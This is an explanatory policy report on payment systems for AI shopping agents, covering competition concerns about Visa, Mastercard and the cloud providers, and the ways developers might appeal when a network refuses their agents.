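In some countries, shoppers can already pay by instant bank transfer instead of by card. Brazil's central bank launched one such system, Pix, in 2020 and required large banks to join. India's system, UPI, dates from 2016 and passed 20 billion payments a month in August 2025. The bank-owned National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs it under the central bank's supervision.

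The table compares these systems with a US card payment and with x402, for a $60 kettle:

| | Card | x402 with USDC | Pix | UPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost | About $2.04 | Under a cent, plus any facilitator's fee and the cost of changing USDC into dollars | About 13 cents | Usually nothing |
| Getting money back | Refund or chargeback | Refund from the seller, unless the payment used escrow | Refund from the seller, or a recovery process for fraud and bank errors | Refund from the seller, or a dispute process between banks |
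| Acceptance | Most online shops | Mainly sellers of data and software services | Shops throughout Brazil | Shops throughout India |
| Who can freeze funds | Issuer, acquirer or processor | Circle | Banks | Banks |

The Pix figure is based on a 2022 estimate by the Bank for International Settlements that Pix cost merchants an average of 0.22% of the payment, compared with about 2.2% for credit cards in Brazil. Indian law has barred fees on ordinary UPI payments to merchants since 2020. These low prices result from public policy as well as technology.

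Pix offers less protection than a card if an agent makes a mistake, because its process for recovering money covers fraud but not mistaken orders. A fraud victim has 80 days to ask their bank to recover the money, and the recipient's bank then freezes whatever remains in the account.

Customers normally approve each bank transfer in an app, so agents also need a way to pay while their users are away. In October 2025 NPCI, OpenAI and the Indian payment company Razorpay announced a pilot of UPI purchases in ChatGPT. The pilot relies partly on a feature that lets users set money aside for a particular merchant. Brazil's Pix Automático, launched in 2025, lets a customer give one approval for a series of regular payments. This would work for a water filter ordered every month, but not for a kettle from a shop the agent has yet to choose.

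A developer that moves from cards to Pix still has to follow rules, but Brazil's central bank sets them. A developer that uses USDC depends on Circle, which can block any address from sending or receiving the coin. In August 2022, after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at addresses linked to the service. Circle can freeze an agent's USDC even if the owner keeps the wallet on a home computer.

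In the United States, an agent buying a kettle has fewer options. Few online shops accept either of the country's instant bank-transfer systems, RTP and FedNow, and most don't take stablecoins directly. The agent could use one of Rain's cards to spend stablecoins at an ordinary shop, but those cards run on Visa's network, so Visa's rules would still apply.

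## Market power and the risk of capture

Several of the companies that agents might want to avoid, including Visa, Google and Amazon, also help run the alternatives. Critics sometimes call this capture, the bending of a rule, standard or regulator to serve the firms it should govern. They may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

- A dominant company writes rules that favour its own products. Evidence would be a rule that treats rivals worse than the company's own equivalent product, for reasons that security or cost can't explain.
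- Incumbents steer a standards body. Evidence would be a particular decision that harmed a competitor, with the votes or drafts that produced it. A list of members isn't enough.
- A public regulator adopts the industry's rules as its own. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding test, which requires showing that the rule serves the industry at the public's expense and that the industry deliberately brought this about. Copying a sensible industry rule doesn't count.

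### How large the companies are

A self-serving rule matters more if customers can't easily leave, and market share gives a rough idea of that.

| Market | Shares of the largest companies |
|---|---|
| UK card payments | Visa and Mastercard together, 99% |
| US debit card payments, 2024 | Visa over 60%, Mastercard under 25% |
| US credit card spending, recent years | Visa about half, Mastercard about a quarter, American Express about a fifth |
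| UK cloud spending | AWS and Microsoft up to 40% each, Google much less |
| Worldwide cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2025 | AWS 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% |

The UK card figure comes from the Payment Systems Regulator, the US debit figures from a Justice Department complaint, and the approximate credit card figures from the Nilson Report. The UK cloud figures come from *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), a policy paper by Britain's competition authority, the CMA, and the worldwide figures from Synergy Research Group. American providers together hold around two-thirds of the European cloud market, according to Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations*.

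These figures cover all customers. Shares of agents' business alone could look quite different while that business is so small.

### The Justice Department's case against Visa

US law requires debit cards to work on at least two unrelated networks, so that merchants can send each payment over the cheapest. In September 2024 the Justice Department sued Visa, alleging that the company had found ways to stop merchants from doing this.

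According to the complaint, many merchants and their banks get Visa's lower prices only if they send it all or nearly all of their eligible debit payments. A merchant that sends some payments to a cheaper network would pay Visa more for the rest, so the smaller network would have to charge little enough to offset that penalty. The complaint also alleges that Visa used generous payments and the threat of extra fees to turn potential competitors, including Apple and PayPal, into partners.

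Visa called the lawsuit meritless. The company said that it was one of many competitors in a growing market, and that businesses chose it because its network was secure and reliable. In June 2025 Judge John Koeltl refused to dismiss the case, which means only that the alleged conduct would be illegal if the Justice Department could prove it.

A year later, Law360's *Visa Beats Securities Class Action, For Good* reported that investors had lost a case related to the lawsuit. They had accused Visa of hiding its debit practices, but the judge found that they hadn't shown this caused their losses. The ruling doesn't settle whether the practices harmed competition.

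The allegation about potential competitors is the most relevant to agents because a company whose agents choose how millions of people pay could take business away from Visa, much as Apple could have. A contract term that paid OpenAI to keep its agents off other networks would be evidence of an improper deal, but Visa's partnership with OpenAI alone is not.

### The merchants' settlement

Merchants have been suing Visa, Mastercard and large banks since 2005 over interchange, the fee that the merchant's bank pays the cardholder's bank on each purchase and then passes on to the merchant. They say the companies colluded to fix these fees. The networks deny this.

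In June 2024, a judge rejected a settlement between merchants and Visa and Mastercard over swipe fees. Another judge, Brian Cogan, gave preliminary approval to a revised settlement on 9 June 2026. *Court approves Visa-Mastercard settlement* (Dautner, 2026) reports that it covers about 12 million merchants and that Cogan found it offered broader relief than the rejected one. Reuters' *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge's approval* (2026) values it at $38 billion, while Law360's *$200B Visa, Mastercard Swipe-Fee Deal Gets Initial Approval* puts it at $200 billion. The higher figure probably includes the estimated value of changes to the networks' rules.

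Under the terms the companies announced in November 2025, interchange on credit cards would fall by 0.1 percentage points for five years, or six cents on a $60 kettle. Merchants could also refuse some categories of credit card, such as commercial cards, while still accepting others. Companies' agents may pay with virtual commercial cards, so a shop that refused those cards to avoid their higher fees could turn away these agents without having any rule about them.

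Retailers' lobbyists objected within hours of the approval, and analysts predicted an appeal, according to *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* (Adams, 2026). Judge Cogan said it was too early to tell whether the objections were widespread or "confined to a vocal minority". In mid-November the networks were still seeking the court's approval, according to Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement*.

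The settlement doesn't prove that anyone fixed prices, since companies also settle to end expensive lawsuits. The networks also win some of these cases. Law360's *Visa, Mastercard Get ATM Fee Antitrust Case Tossed* reports that in autumn 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a long-running class action in which cash machine owners challenged the networks' fee rules.

### How a rule can raise a rival's costs

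In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a dominant company can weaken or drive out rivals by making their business more expensive to run. This is less conspicuous than selling at a loss, and it lets the company keep its own prices where they are or even raise them.

Token requirements have already led to one such case. When a customer adds a Mastercard debit card to a phone wallet, a token replaces the card number, and Mastercard holds the record that links the two. A rival network can't process the payment unless Mastercard gives it the real number. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Mastercard supplied the number for purchases in shops but refused to for online ones, so merchants couldn't use a cheaper network online. In a settlement that became final in 2023, Mastercard agreed to supply the numbers for online purchases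 too.

The same question arises when an agent pays with a debit card token, because the shop's choice of network again depends on who can convert the token. The US rule requiring two networks doesn't apply to credit cards, so a credit card token could tie the agent's purchase to one network without breaking the rule.

Registration fees and liability discounts could also raise rivals' costs. If a network charged every developer $50,000 a year for registration, a large developer whose agent places 5 million orders a year would pay one cent per order, while a small developer whose agent places 20,000 would pay $2.50.

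The network also covers merchants' losses on disputed orders, but only if the agent is registered. Suppose one in every 100 of the small developer's $60 orders ends in a complete loss. If its agent were unregistered, merchants would lose an average of 60 cents per order. The small developer's cheapest option is to skip registration and pay merchants that 60 cents, which still leaves its costs 59 cents per order above its rival's.

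The discount may be fair. If registration prevents 60 cents of losses per order, the discount reflects a real saving, but if it prevents only 20 cents, the other 40 cents is a penalty for not registering. Judging a real scheme would require the network's figures for losses from registered and unregistered agents, which Visa's published description of the Trusted Agent Protocol doesn't include. Visa's developer guide doesn't give a registration price either, so the idea that fees will keep small developers out is only a suspicion.

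### What the UK found about cloud providers

In July 2025 an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services. It also found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers on Azure, its own cloud. A company whose agent relies on a Microsoft database might therefore pay more to run that database on Amazon's cloud than on Azure, even if Amazon's own service were cheaper.

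Microsoft's software licensing is the best-supported example of a company raising its rivals' costs in the markets that agents depend on, because a public authority examined the prices and published a finding. Microsoft disagreed with the inquiry's conclusions and said the cloud market had never been so competitive. The finding is about software licences in general and doesn't show that Microsoft wrote its rules on agents to hurt anyone.

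The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose to negotiate voluntary changes instead. Both companies agreed to give UK customers who switch provider at least 180 days to move their data out for free, up from 90 days at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. They have also adopted common standards for connecting AI agents to their services, which the CMA thinks might eventually make switching clouds easier.

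Competitors doubted that this would be enough. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact", according to IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) says that AI services now give customers "unprecedented freedom to choose". But in October the CMA said Amazon and Microsoft could do more, and that it would keep the option of a full cloud investigation under review, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

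The CMA took a firmer approach to Microsoft's software. It had seen no material progress on licence prices, and in October it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, including Windows and office programs. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. If the CMA goes ahead, its next steps could include work on cloud licensing and AI features, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision*.

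### The EU's plan to regulate AWS and Azure

The EU may impose binding duties on AWS and Azure sooner. In November 2025, it opened investigations into whether to designate them as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which already covers Apple's and Google's app stores. Neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds, but the European Commission can designate a service anyway if businesses depend on it to reach their customers and its position is well established.

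In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that both AWS and Azure qualify, citing high switching costs, very large customer bases and years of market leadership (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It also said that AI tools had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud, and that the two providers seemed to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own systems.

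*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission had a draft decision by early October. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026), citing Reuters, still described the designation as upcoming. Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply once designated.

The Commission is separately investigating whether the law's current duties suit cloud services. It wrote many of them with app stores and other consumer platforms in mind, so a designation alone may do little to help a developer move an agent's identities and logs from AWS to another cloud.

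### Companies that write the rules and sell agents

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each set rules that outside agents have to follow, and each sells an AI agent or assistant of its own:

| Company | Rules it writes | Its own product | Evidence of favouring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its store's Conditions of Use and AWS's terms | Rufus and Buy for Me | It blocks Meta's agent and plans to block others. It says the reasons are security, privacy and transparency. |
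| Google | Google Play's policies, plus a large share of the votes on UCP | Gemini | It bars other apps from using a powerful Android service to act autonomously, while Gemini can carry out tasks inside apps. |
| Microsoft | Azure's code of conduct and the access system for agents in many companies | Copilot | Some rivals complain that they can't connect fully to its software. The CMA has made no finding on this. |

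It is well documented that Amazon and Google treat outside agents differently, but not why. Amazon has advertising income to protect, but it also has to protect customers' addresses and payment details. If Amazon refused a competitor's agent that identified itself, never saw a password and passed a security audit, security would be a much less convincing explanation.

The CMA is examining whether other AI companies can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot, according to *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026). This may matter more to companies than anything in Azure's terms, because an office agent that can't open its user's email or spreadsheets isn't much use, even if Azure lets it run freely.

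### Has anyone steered a standards body?

An American dispute over electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, shows what proof of capture would look like. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. Many states and cities routinely adopted the code as law, so the association's vote could keep plastic conduit out of buildings across the country. Steel producers recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to shield the country's largest producer of steel conduit from antitrust liability.

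There is no comparable evidence about the protocols for agents' payments. People from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO Alliance's payments group, and Google and Shopify may hold half the votes on UCP's council. These companies could use their positions to steer a standard, but their participation also brings in engineers who know how card payments fail. Evidence of steering might be a final version that dropped a draft's option to use a mandate with bank transfers, without a technical reason and over other members' objections.

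### Have public regulators adopted the industry's rules?

Nevada openly wrote the card industry's security standard into law. That alone isn't capture, because requiring shops to protect card numbers also helps their customers.

The Federal Reserve's cap on debit card fees is a more troubling example. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that large banks receive on debit payments in proportion to the banks' costs. The Fed first proposed a cap of 12 cents per payment. After banks lobbied hard against it, the final rule allowed 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase price (24 cents on a $60 purchase), and another cent for banks that met fraud-prevention standards.

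A truck stop in North Dakota challenged the rule, and in 2025 a district judge agreed that the rule let banks recover costs the law didn't allow. Law360 reports that the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the cap in October 2026.

The Federal Reserve therefore moved towards the banks' position, and the courts later rejected the result. This does not prove capture. The law was hard to interpret, and another appeals court had upheld most of the same rule in 2014, so the Federal Reserve may simply have made a legal mistake.

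Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* reports that some smaller British cloud providers complain that the largest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, used to run Amazon's UK business. He rightly took no part in the March decision, but it spared Amazon a formal investigation.

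The CMA said that negotiation would bring results faster. It has also published findings against both companies and proposed new powers over Microsoft, which an authority serving their interests would be unlikely to do.

The United States so far has little public regulation of agents' payments to capture. The risk of capture will grow if legislators start writing rules, because the card networks will be able to offer them a finished system, while small developers and shoppers will have much less to offer.

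### The case for the networks

Defenders of the card networks can point out that the networks compete with each other for agents. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and UnionPay have each built their own scheme, and American Express's promise to cover registered agents' mistakes is the kind of offer that competition should produce. Large AI developers also have bargaining power, since every network wants their agents to use its cards.

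Competition among payment networks helps shoppers more than it helps small developers. A shopper needs only one card that works with an agent, but the agent's developer needs nearly every network, because an agent that couldn't use Visa cards would be useless for about half of US credit card spending. Visa could therefore impose a burdensome condition on small developers even while competing fiercely with Mastercard for cardholders.

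Open protocols offer some protection too. Developers can read AP2 or UCP before building anything, and a biased rule is easier to spot in a public specification than in a private contract. Openness helps less with fees and admission decisions, which a network can keep out of the specification.

The networks' supporters can also argue that fragmented rules would leave merchants to deal with fraud. If every network, state and traffic-screening firm had its own test for a trustworthy agent, a small shop couldn't keep up and would have to either block most agents or accept orders it couldn't check. Merchants already bear the loss on many fraudulent online orders.

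This is a good reason to have a common way of recognising agents, but one network doesn't need to control who can use it. The Federal Trade Commission's order against Mastercard left the tokens and their theft protection in place, and required Mastercard only to give competing networks the numbers they needed.

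## Publication, appeal and public oversight

Competition law can restrain a large network, but a lawsuit may take years. If Visa turns down a small developer's shopping agent, the developer needs to know within days which requirement it failed and whom to ask for a review. A shop that wants the agent's orders and a user whose agent can no longer pay are in a weaker position, because neither applied to Visa.

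### What five companies promise

| Company and decision | Is the rule public? | Notice | Reasons | Appeal | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa refuses or removes an agent | Partly | No procedure in the developer guide | No procedure in the developer guide | No procedure in the developer guide | Visa |
| Mastercard refuses or removes an agent | Little on agents in the public rules | Nothing specific to agents | Nothing specific to agents | Banks can have penalties reviewed | Mastercard |
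| PayPal limits an account | Yes, but some criteria are confidential | Generally yes | Not necessarily in full | The customer can ask for access back, then usually go to arbitration | PayPal, then an arbitrator |
| AWS suspends an account | Yes | Yes, but the suspension can start at once | The agreement lists grounds for suspension, but AWS can end the contract without one | A lawsuit, as Parler brought | A judge |
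| Cloudflare removes an agent from its list | Yes, in outline | It announced Perplexity's removal publicly | It published its reasons in that case | Site owners can still admit the agent | Cloudflare, then each site owner |

A company may do more in practice than its terms promise, but the only outside reviewers in the table are arbitrators and judges. Cloudflare's long public explanation concerned a famous company, and a two-person start-up probably couldn't expect one.

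Visa says it omits "proprietary and competitive information" and some security details from its public rulebook to protect cardholders and merchants and keep its system sound. The security omissions are easy to defend, because if Visa announced that it investigates any agent with 20 declined payments in an hour, a thief would stop at 19. That reason doesn't justify withholding competitive information, and an outsider can't tell which kind of text is missing.

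Visa offers the public a form for reporting possible breaches of its rules, and it refers cardholders to their issuer for questions about a payment. This works for a shopper who doesn't recognise a charge, but the issuer doesn't run Visa's agent registry.

Merchants have a similar problem with MATCH, Mastercard's list of merchants that acquirers have dropped. An entry lasts five years, and a merchant that disputes its entry generally has to persuade the acquirer that made it.

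Users in the UK have somewhat better options. If a bank declines every payment from a user's agent, the user can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. Freshfields says that people generally have a right under UK data protection law to know when software alone makes a decision about them, and to ask for a human review. That right is meant for decisions with serious effects, so a declined payment for a kettle might not qualify. Only individuals have the right, so a company that develops agents can't use it.

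### What a contract claim can achieve

A developer can win a contract claim only against a company that broke a contract with it. A developer that registers with Visa directly is better placed than most shops, which have no contract with Visa. If the developer's agent connects through an Enabler, the developer may have a claim only against the Enabler.

Proving a breach is harder, because these contracts give the provider a lot of discretion, as Parler found with AWS. A developer that proves an immediate suspension was wrongful might still recover only a month's losses, because AWS could have ended the contract with 30 days' notice.

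The contract may also cap the payout. AWS has long limited its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Suppose a developer pays $300 a month and loses $200,000 in sales while its agents are offline. It could recover at most $3,600, and might recover nothing because AWS also excludes liability for lost profits.

English law offers developers a little more protection. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a company may have to act honestly and rationally when it makes a decision under a contract. This could help a developer refused service for an absurd reason, but courts have been reluctant to apply the principle to a plain right to end a contract.

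### Constitutional claims and arbitration clauses

The US First Amendment restrains governments and generally doesn't bind private companies. The Supreme Court took a narrow view of the exceptions in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), holding that the First Amendment didn't bind a private non-profit that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels. A court would be even less likely to apply it to Visa, because no government chose Visa to run the payment network. If an official had coerced Visa, as in the Backpage case, the developer's claim would be against the official.

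Many disputes never reach a judge. PayPal's US agreement requires individual arbitration for most claims. A customer can avoid this by using a small claims court or by opting out within 30 days of first accepting the terms.

*American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) shows how an individual arbitration clause can make a network's rule too expensive to challenge. Merchants wanted to sue together over a rule that made them take American Express credit cards if they wanted to take its charge cards, but their contracts required individual arbitration. The Supreme Court enforced the clause even though the expert evidence would have cost each merchant at least several hundred thousand dollars and the most any of them could have won was $38,549.

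Arbitration may suit a developer with $5,000 frozen in a PayPal account, since it can be quicker and cheaper than going to court. But arbitrators usually decide in private, and their decisions don't bind the next arbitrator. If a company refuses 100 developers under the same unfair rule, each may have to prove the same facts. An arbitration clause doesn't bind a public authority that never signed it, so public authorities avoid this repetition.

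### What public authorities have done

Few binding rules deal with agents' payments specifically. Most of what authorities have published explains older rules or asks questions:

| Authority or law | Position on agents' payments | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Asked in August 2025 who may act as a consumer's "representative" for bank data | No, this was a consultation. Regulation E is binding but doesn't mention AI agents. |
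| US banking regulators | Banks' existing duties apply when they deal with agents | Existing rules are binding; staff articles are not |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Published expectations in November 2026 and plans a fuller framework | The Consumer Duty and licensing rules behind the expectations are binding. The framework doesn't exist yet. |
| Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | Asked for work on the risks in March 2026 | No |
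| EU payment law | Requires customer authentication and consent | PSD2 is binding. Negotiators provisionally agreed on its replacement in November 2025. |
| EU AI Act | Has no provisions for purchasing agents | Yes, for the AI systems it covers |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) note | Suggests agent registries, identity checks and supervised tests | No, it gives only its authors' views |

Clemens's *Agentic Commerce is Coming* said in early 2026 that neither the US Congress nor the executive branch had proposed changing outdated rules to suit agents' purchases. Clemens, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the CFPB to confirm that consumers don't lose all their rights to dispute errors when they authorise an agent. Shaffer's *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Payments* (2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta article that creates no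 duties, asks whether the technology is a significant improvement or just speeds up an already complex system.

US authorities have also lost one way to supervise the companies involved. In 2024 the CFPB adopted a rule that let it examine large payment apps and digital wallets handling at least 50 million consumer payments a year. Congress repealed the rule in May 2025, and the CFPB can't adopt a substantially similar one without a new statute. Federal banking regulators can still examine card networks as suppliers to banks, but they don't hear appeals from developers. President Trump's fair-banking order doesn't cover the networks' own rules.

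British authorities have published much more. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Regulated firms remain responsible for AI systems they get from other companies, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a wallet an agent controls.

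The FCA has therefore largely left banks and payment companies to decide whether to admit agents. Its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, could lead them to either decision. Freshfields asks whether the duty requires a bank to accommodate customers who want to pay through agents, but also says that firms may have to restrict agents altogether if controls are weak.

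Some agent developers may need the FCA's permission as well as a card network's. The FCA says that calling a company a technology provider doesn't exempt it from authorisation, and Albu lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require it. An agent might need an authorised company behind it if it arranges a loan for a sofa, but perhaps not if it only buys the sofa with a card token. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA followed up on 30 November with examples of good and poor practice and said agents need clear limits.

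In March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether agents' payments required regulatory changes, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). The FCA's chief data officer presented its plans in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) says the planned framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

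The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new UK rules to cover liability, authentication, fraud and consumer protection. Regulators may split authorisation into stages, for example, because a user who gives an agent £100 a month hasn't approved any particular payment. These priorities are sensible, but they might not help a developer that Visa refused without explanation.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in ways that created such a threat, but warned that a firm deciding whether to use agents might ignore costs that fall on others, such as more payment fraud. Seers (2026) reported that by June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, was saying that its frameworks "were not built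 to contemplate autonomous agents". In November the committee examined what could happen if many agents responded to the same information at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The UK Treasury can also designate a company, including a cloud provider, as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then impose binding rules on it. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told Parliament on 1 April that the Treasury hadn't designated any companies. Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", while a minister expected the first decisions that year, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Designation is meant to keep services such as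 AWS running for banks, and it wouldn't give a developer a way to challenge a suspended account.

EU law has more binding rules, but lawmakers wrote them with people in mind. Freshfields notes that no current EU or UK authentication rule explicitly covers a payment started by a non-human. PSD2 requires payment systems' access rules to be objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, but this requirement protects licensed payment companies. A developer that only passes tokens to shops may not be one, so it may be unable to use the requirement to challenge a refusal.

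The law firm Linklaters points out that the AI Act predates purchases by AI agents and has no provisions for them. The Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not AI that chooses everyday products for a shopper. Complying with the Act doesn't entitle an agent to a card token.

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, by IMF staff members Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), advises payment networks to build global agent registries with identity checks, fraud monitoring and reputation scores. It suggests that regulators consider "Know Your Agent" requirements, which would link each agent to a legal entity, and let companies test agents under supervision. It also recommends ways to stop a faulty agent, with clear authority and gradual responses instead of abrupt shutdowns. Reputation scores would make appeals more important, because a developer with a low score could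 lose most of its sales even if no network refused its agent.

### Published criteria and independent appeals

The simplest remedy would be to require networks, cloud providers and traffic-screening firms to publish what an agent must prove, and to tell a refused developer which requirement it failed. This should take little effort, since a company that refuses agents must already have some basis for refusing them. The UK has a similar rule for payment firms, which must usually give 90 days' notice and specific reasons when they end a customer contract made since 28 April 2026.

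A company could publish its admission criteria while keeping its fraud-detection thresholds secret. A more likely problem is that the criteria would be too vague. Visa already tells acquirers to keep out merchants that could harm its brand, and developers would learn almost nothing from a similar rule for agents. A requirement that users dispute fewer than one in 200 of an agent's orders would be much easier to meet and to check.

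In an independent appeal, an outside reviewer could confidentially read evidence that the company can't publish and order it to reconsider. If a network refused 500 developers a year and a fifth of them appealed, reviews at $3,000 each would cost $300,000 a year. Visa could easily pay that, but a small Enabler might struggle to pay for its own share of such cases.

The EU's Digital Services Act already lets users of online platforms take some disputes to certified outside bodies. Platforms must cooperate in good faith, but the decisions aren't binding, so a platform that loses doesn't have to change anything. For agents, delay could be just as damaging, because a start-up may run out of money while its appeal is pending. Restoring every agent immediately would help fraudsters, but a network could let the agent make small purchases, say up to $50 each, until the reviewer decides, unless there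 was evidence of theft.

### A duty to admit agents, or a public licence

A duty to admit would go further by requiring a network to accept any agent that meets the criteria. The duty would help most when a network wanted to exclude an agent that pointed users to cheaper ways to pay. But merchants and issuers would bear many of the losses from a bad agent, so they would want developers to carry insurance, as PSD2 requires of some payment companies.

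The duty on networks could fail as earlier ones did. European banks had to admit licensed apps but made them go through extra steps, and Apple allowed outside links but charged a 27% fee. The duty would need limits on fees and someone to enforce them. It also wouldn't require shops to admit the agent.

Under a public licensing system, a regulator would decide which companies may offer agents that spend money, and payment networks would have to recognise its decisions. Developers would get reasons for those decisions and could challenge them in court, as they can with EU payment licences. The regulator would need staff who can test agents, and applicants would pay for lawyers and wait months. Licensing could protect the large developers that can best afford it. A licence would also become outdated if the developer replaced the agent's AI model a week after receiving it, although the FCA says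 it will keep assessing agent products as they change.

Governments might be tempted to use a licence for other purposes. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests adapting the payment controls already used against money laundering and sanctions evasion. If networks had to block every unlicensed agent, a regulator could shut down an agent across the economy by withdrawing its licence. That would help against a dangerous agent, but withdrawing a licence by mistake would do far more harm than one company refusing to serve the agent.

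The UK may avoid a separate licence. The Mills Review, a study of AI that the FCA published in July 2026, favours developing standards for trusted agents through existing work on sharing financial data, according to GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the review calls for data on what an agent was trying to achieve, what it could see and what happened as a result. This data would also help a developer show in an appeal that its agent had behaved properly.

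### Would early regulation slow useful services?

*Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a response from the British banking trade body UK Finance, argues against introducing new regulation and guidance prematurely. Clemens quotes Jodie Kelley, head of the Electronic Transactions Association, a US payments trade body, telling Congress that existing principles such as consent and liability apply to agents.

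The technology's recent history supports waiting to regulate. If a regulator had required AP2's cart mandates in autumn 2025, the rule would have been out of date by April 2026, when Google replaced them. A developer could have spent those months building a feature to comply with the rule, even though no shop needed it. Agents also still make so few purchases that a regulator would have little evidence about which failures are common.

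But waiting also has risks. Clemens argues that the longer agents' purchases grow without clear rules, the more likely expensive workarounds are to become the industry standard. Writing about public services, Tom Loosemore, a former British government digital official, warns in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) that large technology companies will shape the rules to suit themselves if the government waits for agents to arrive.

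The companies haven't always helped regulators keep up. In October four British regulators, working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. They wrote to ministers about these agents in November. Loosemore quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

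The objection to early regulation is strongest against licensing, which would require a regulator to decide now what a safe agent looks like. A duty to admit agents has partly the same problem, because someone must define which agents qualify. Published reasons for refusals and independent appeals don't depend on any particular protocol or model, and they would cost little while few developers are applying. They would also create a record of who was refused and why, which regulators would need before writing stricter rules.
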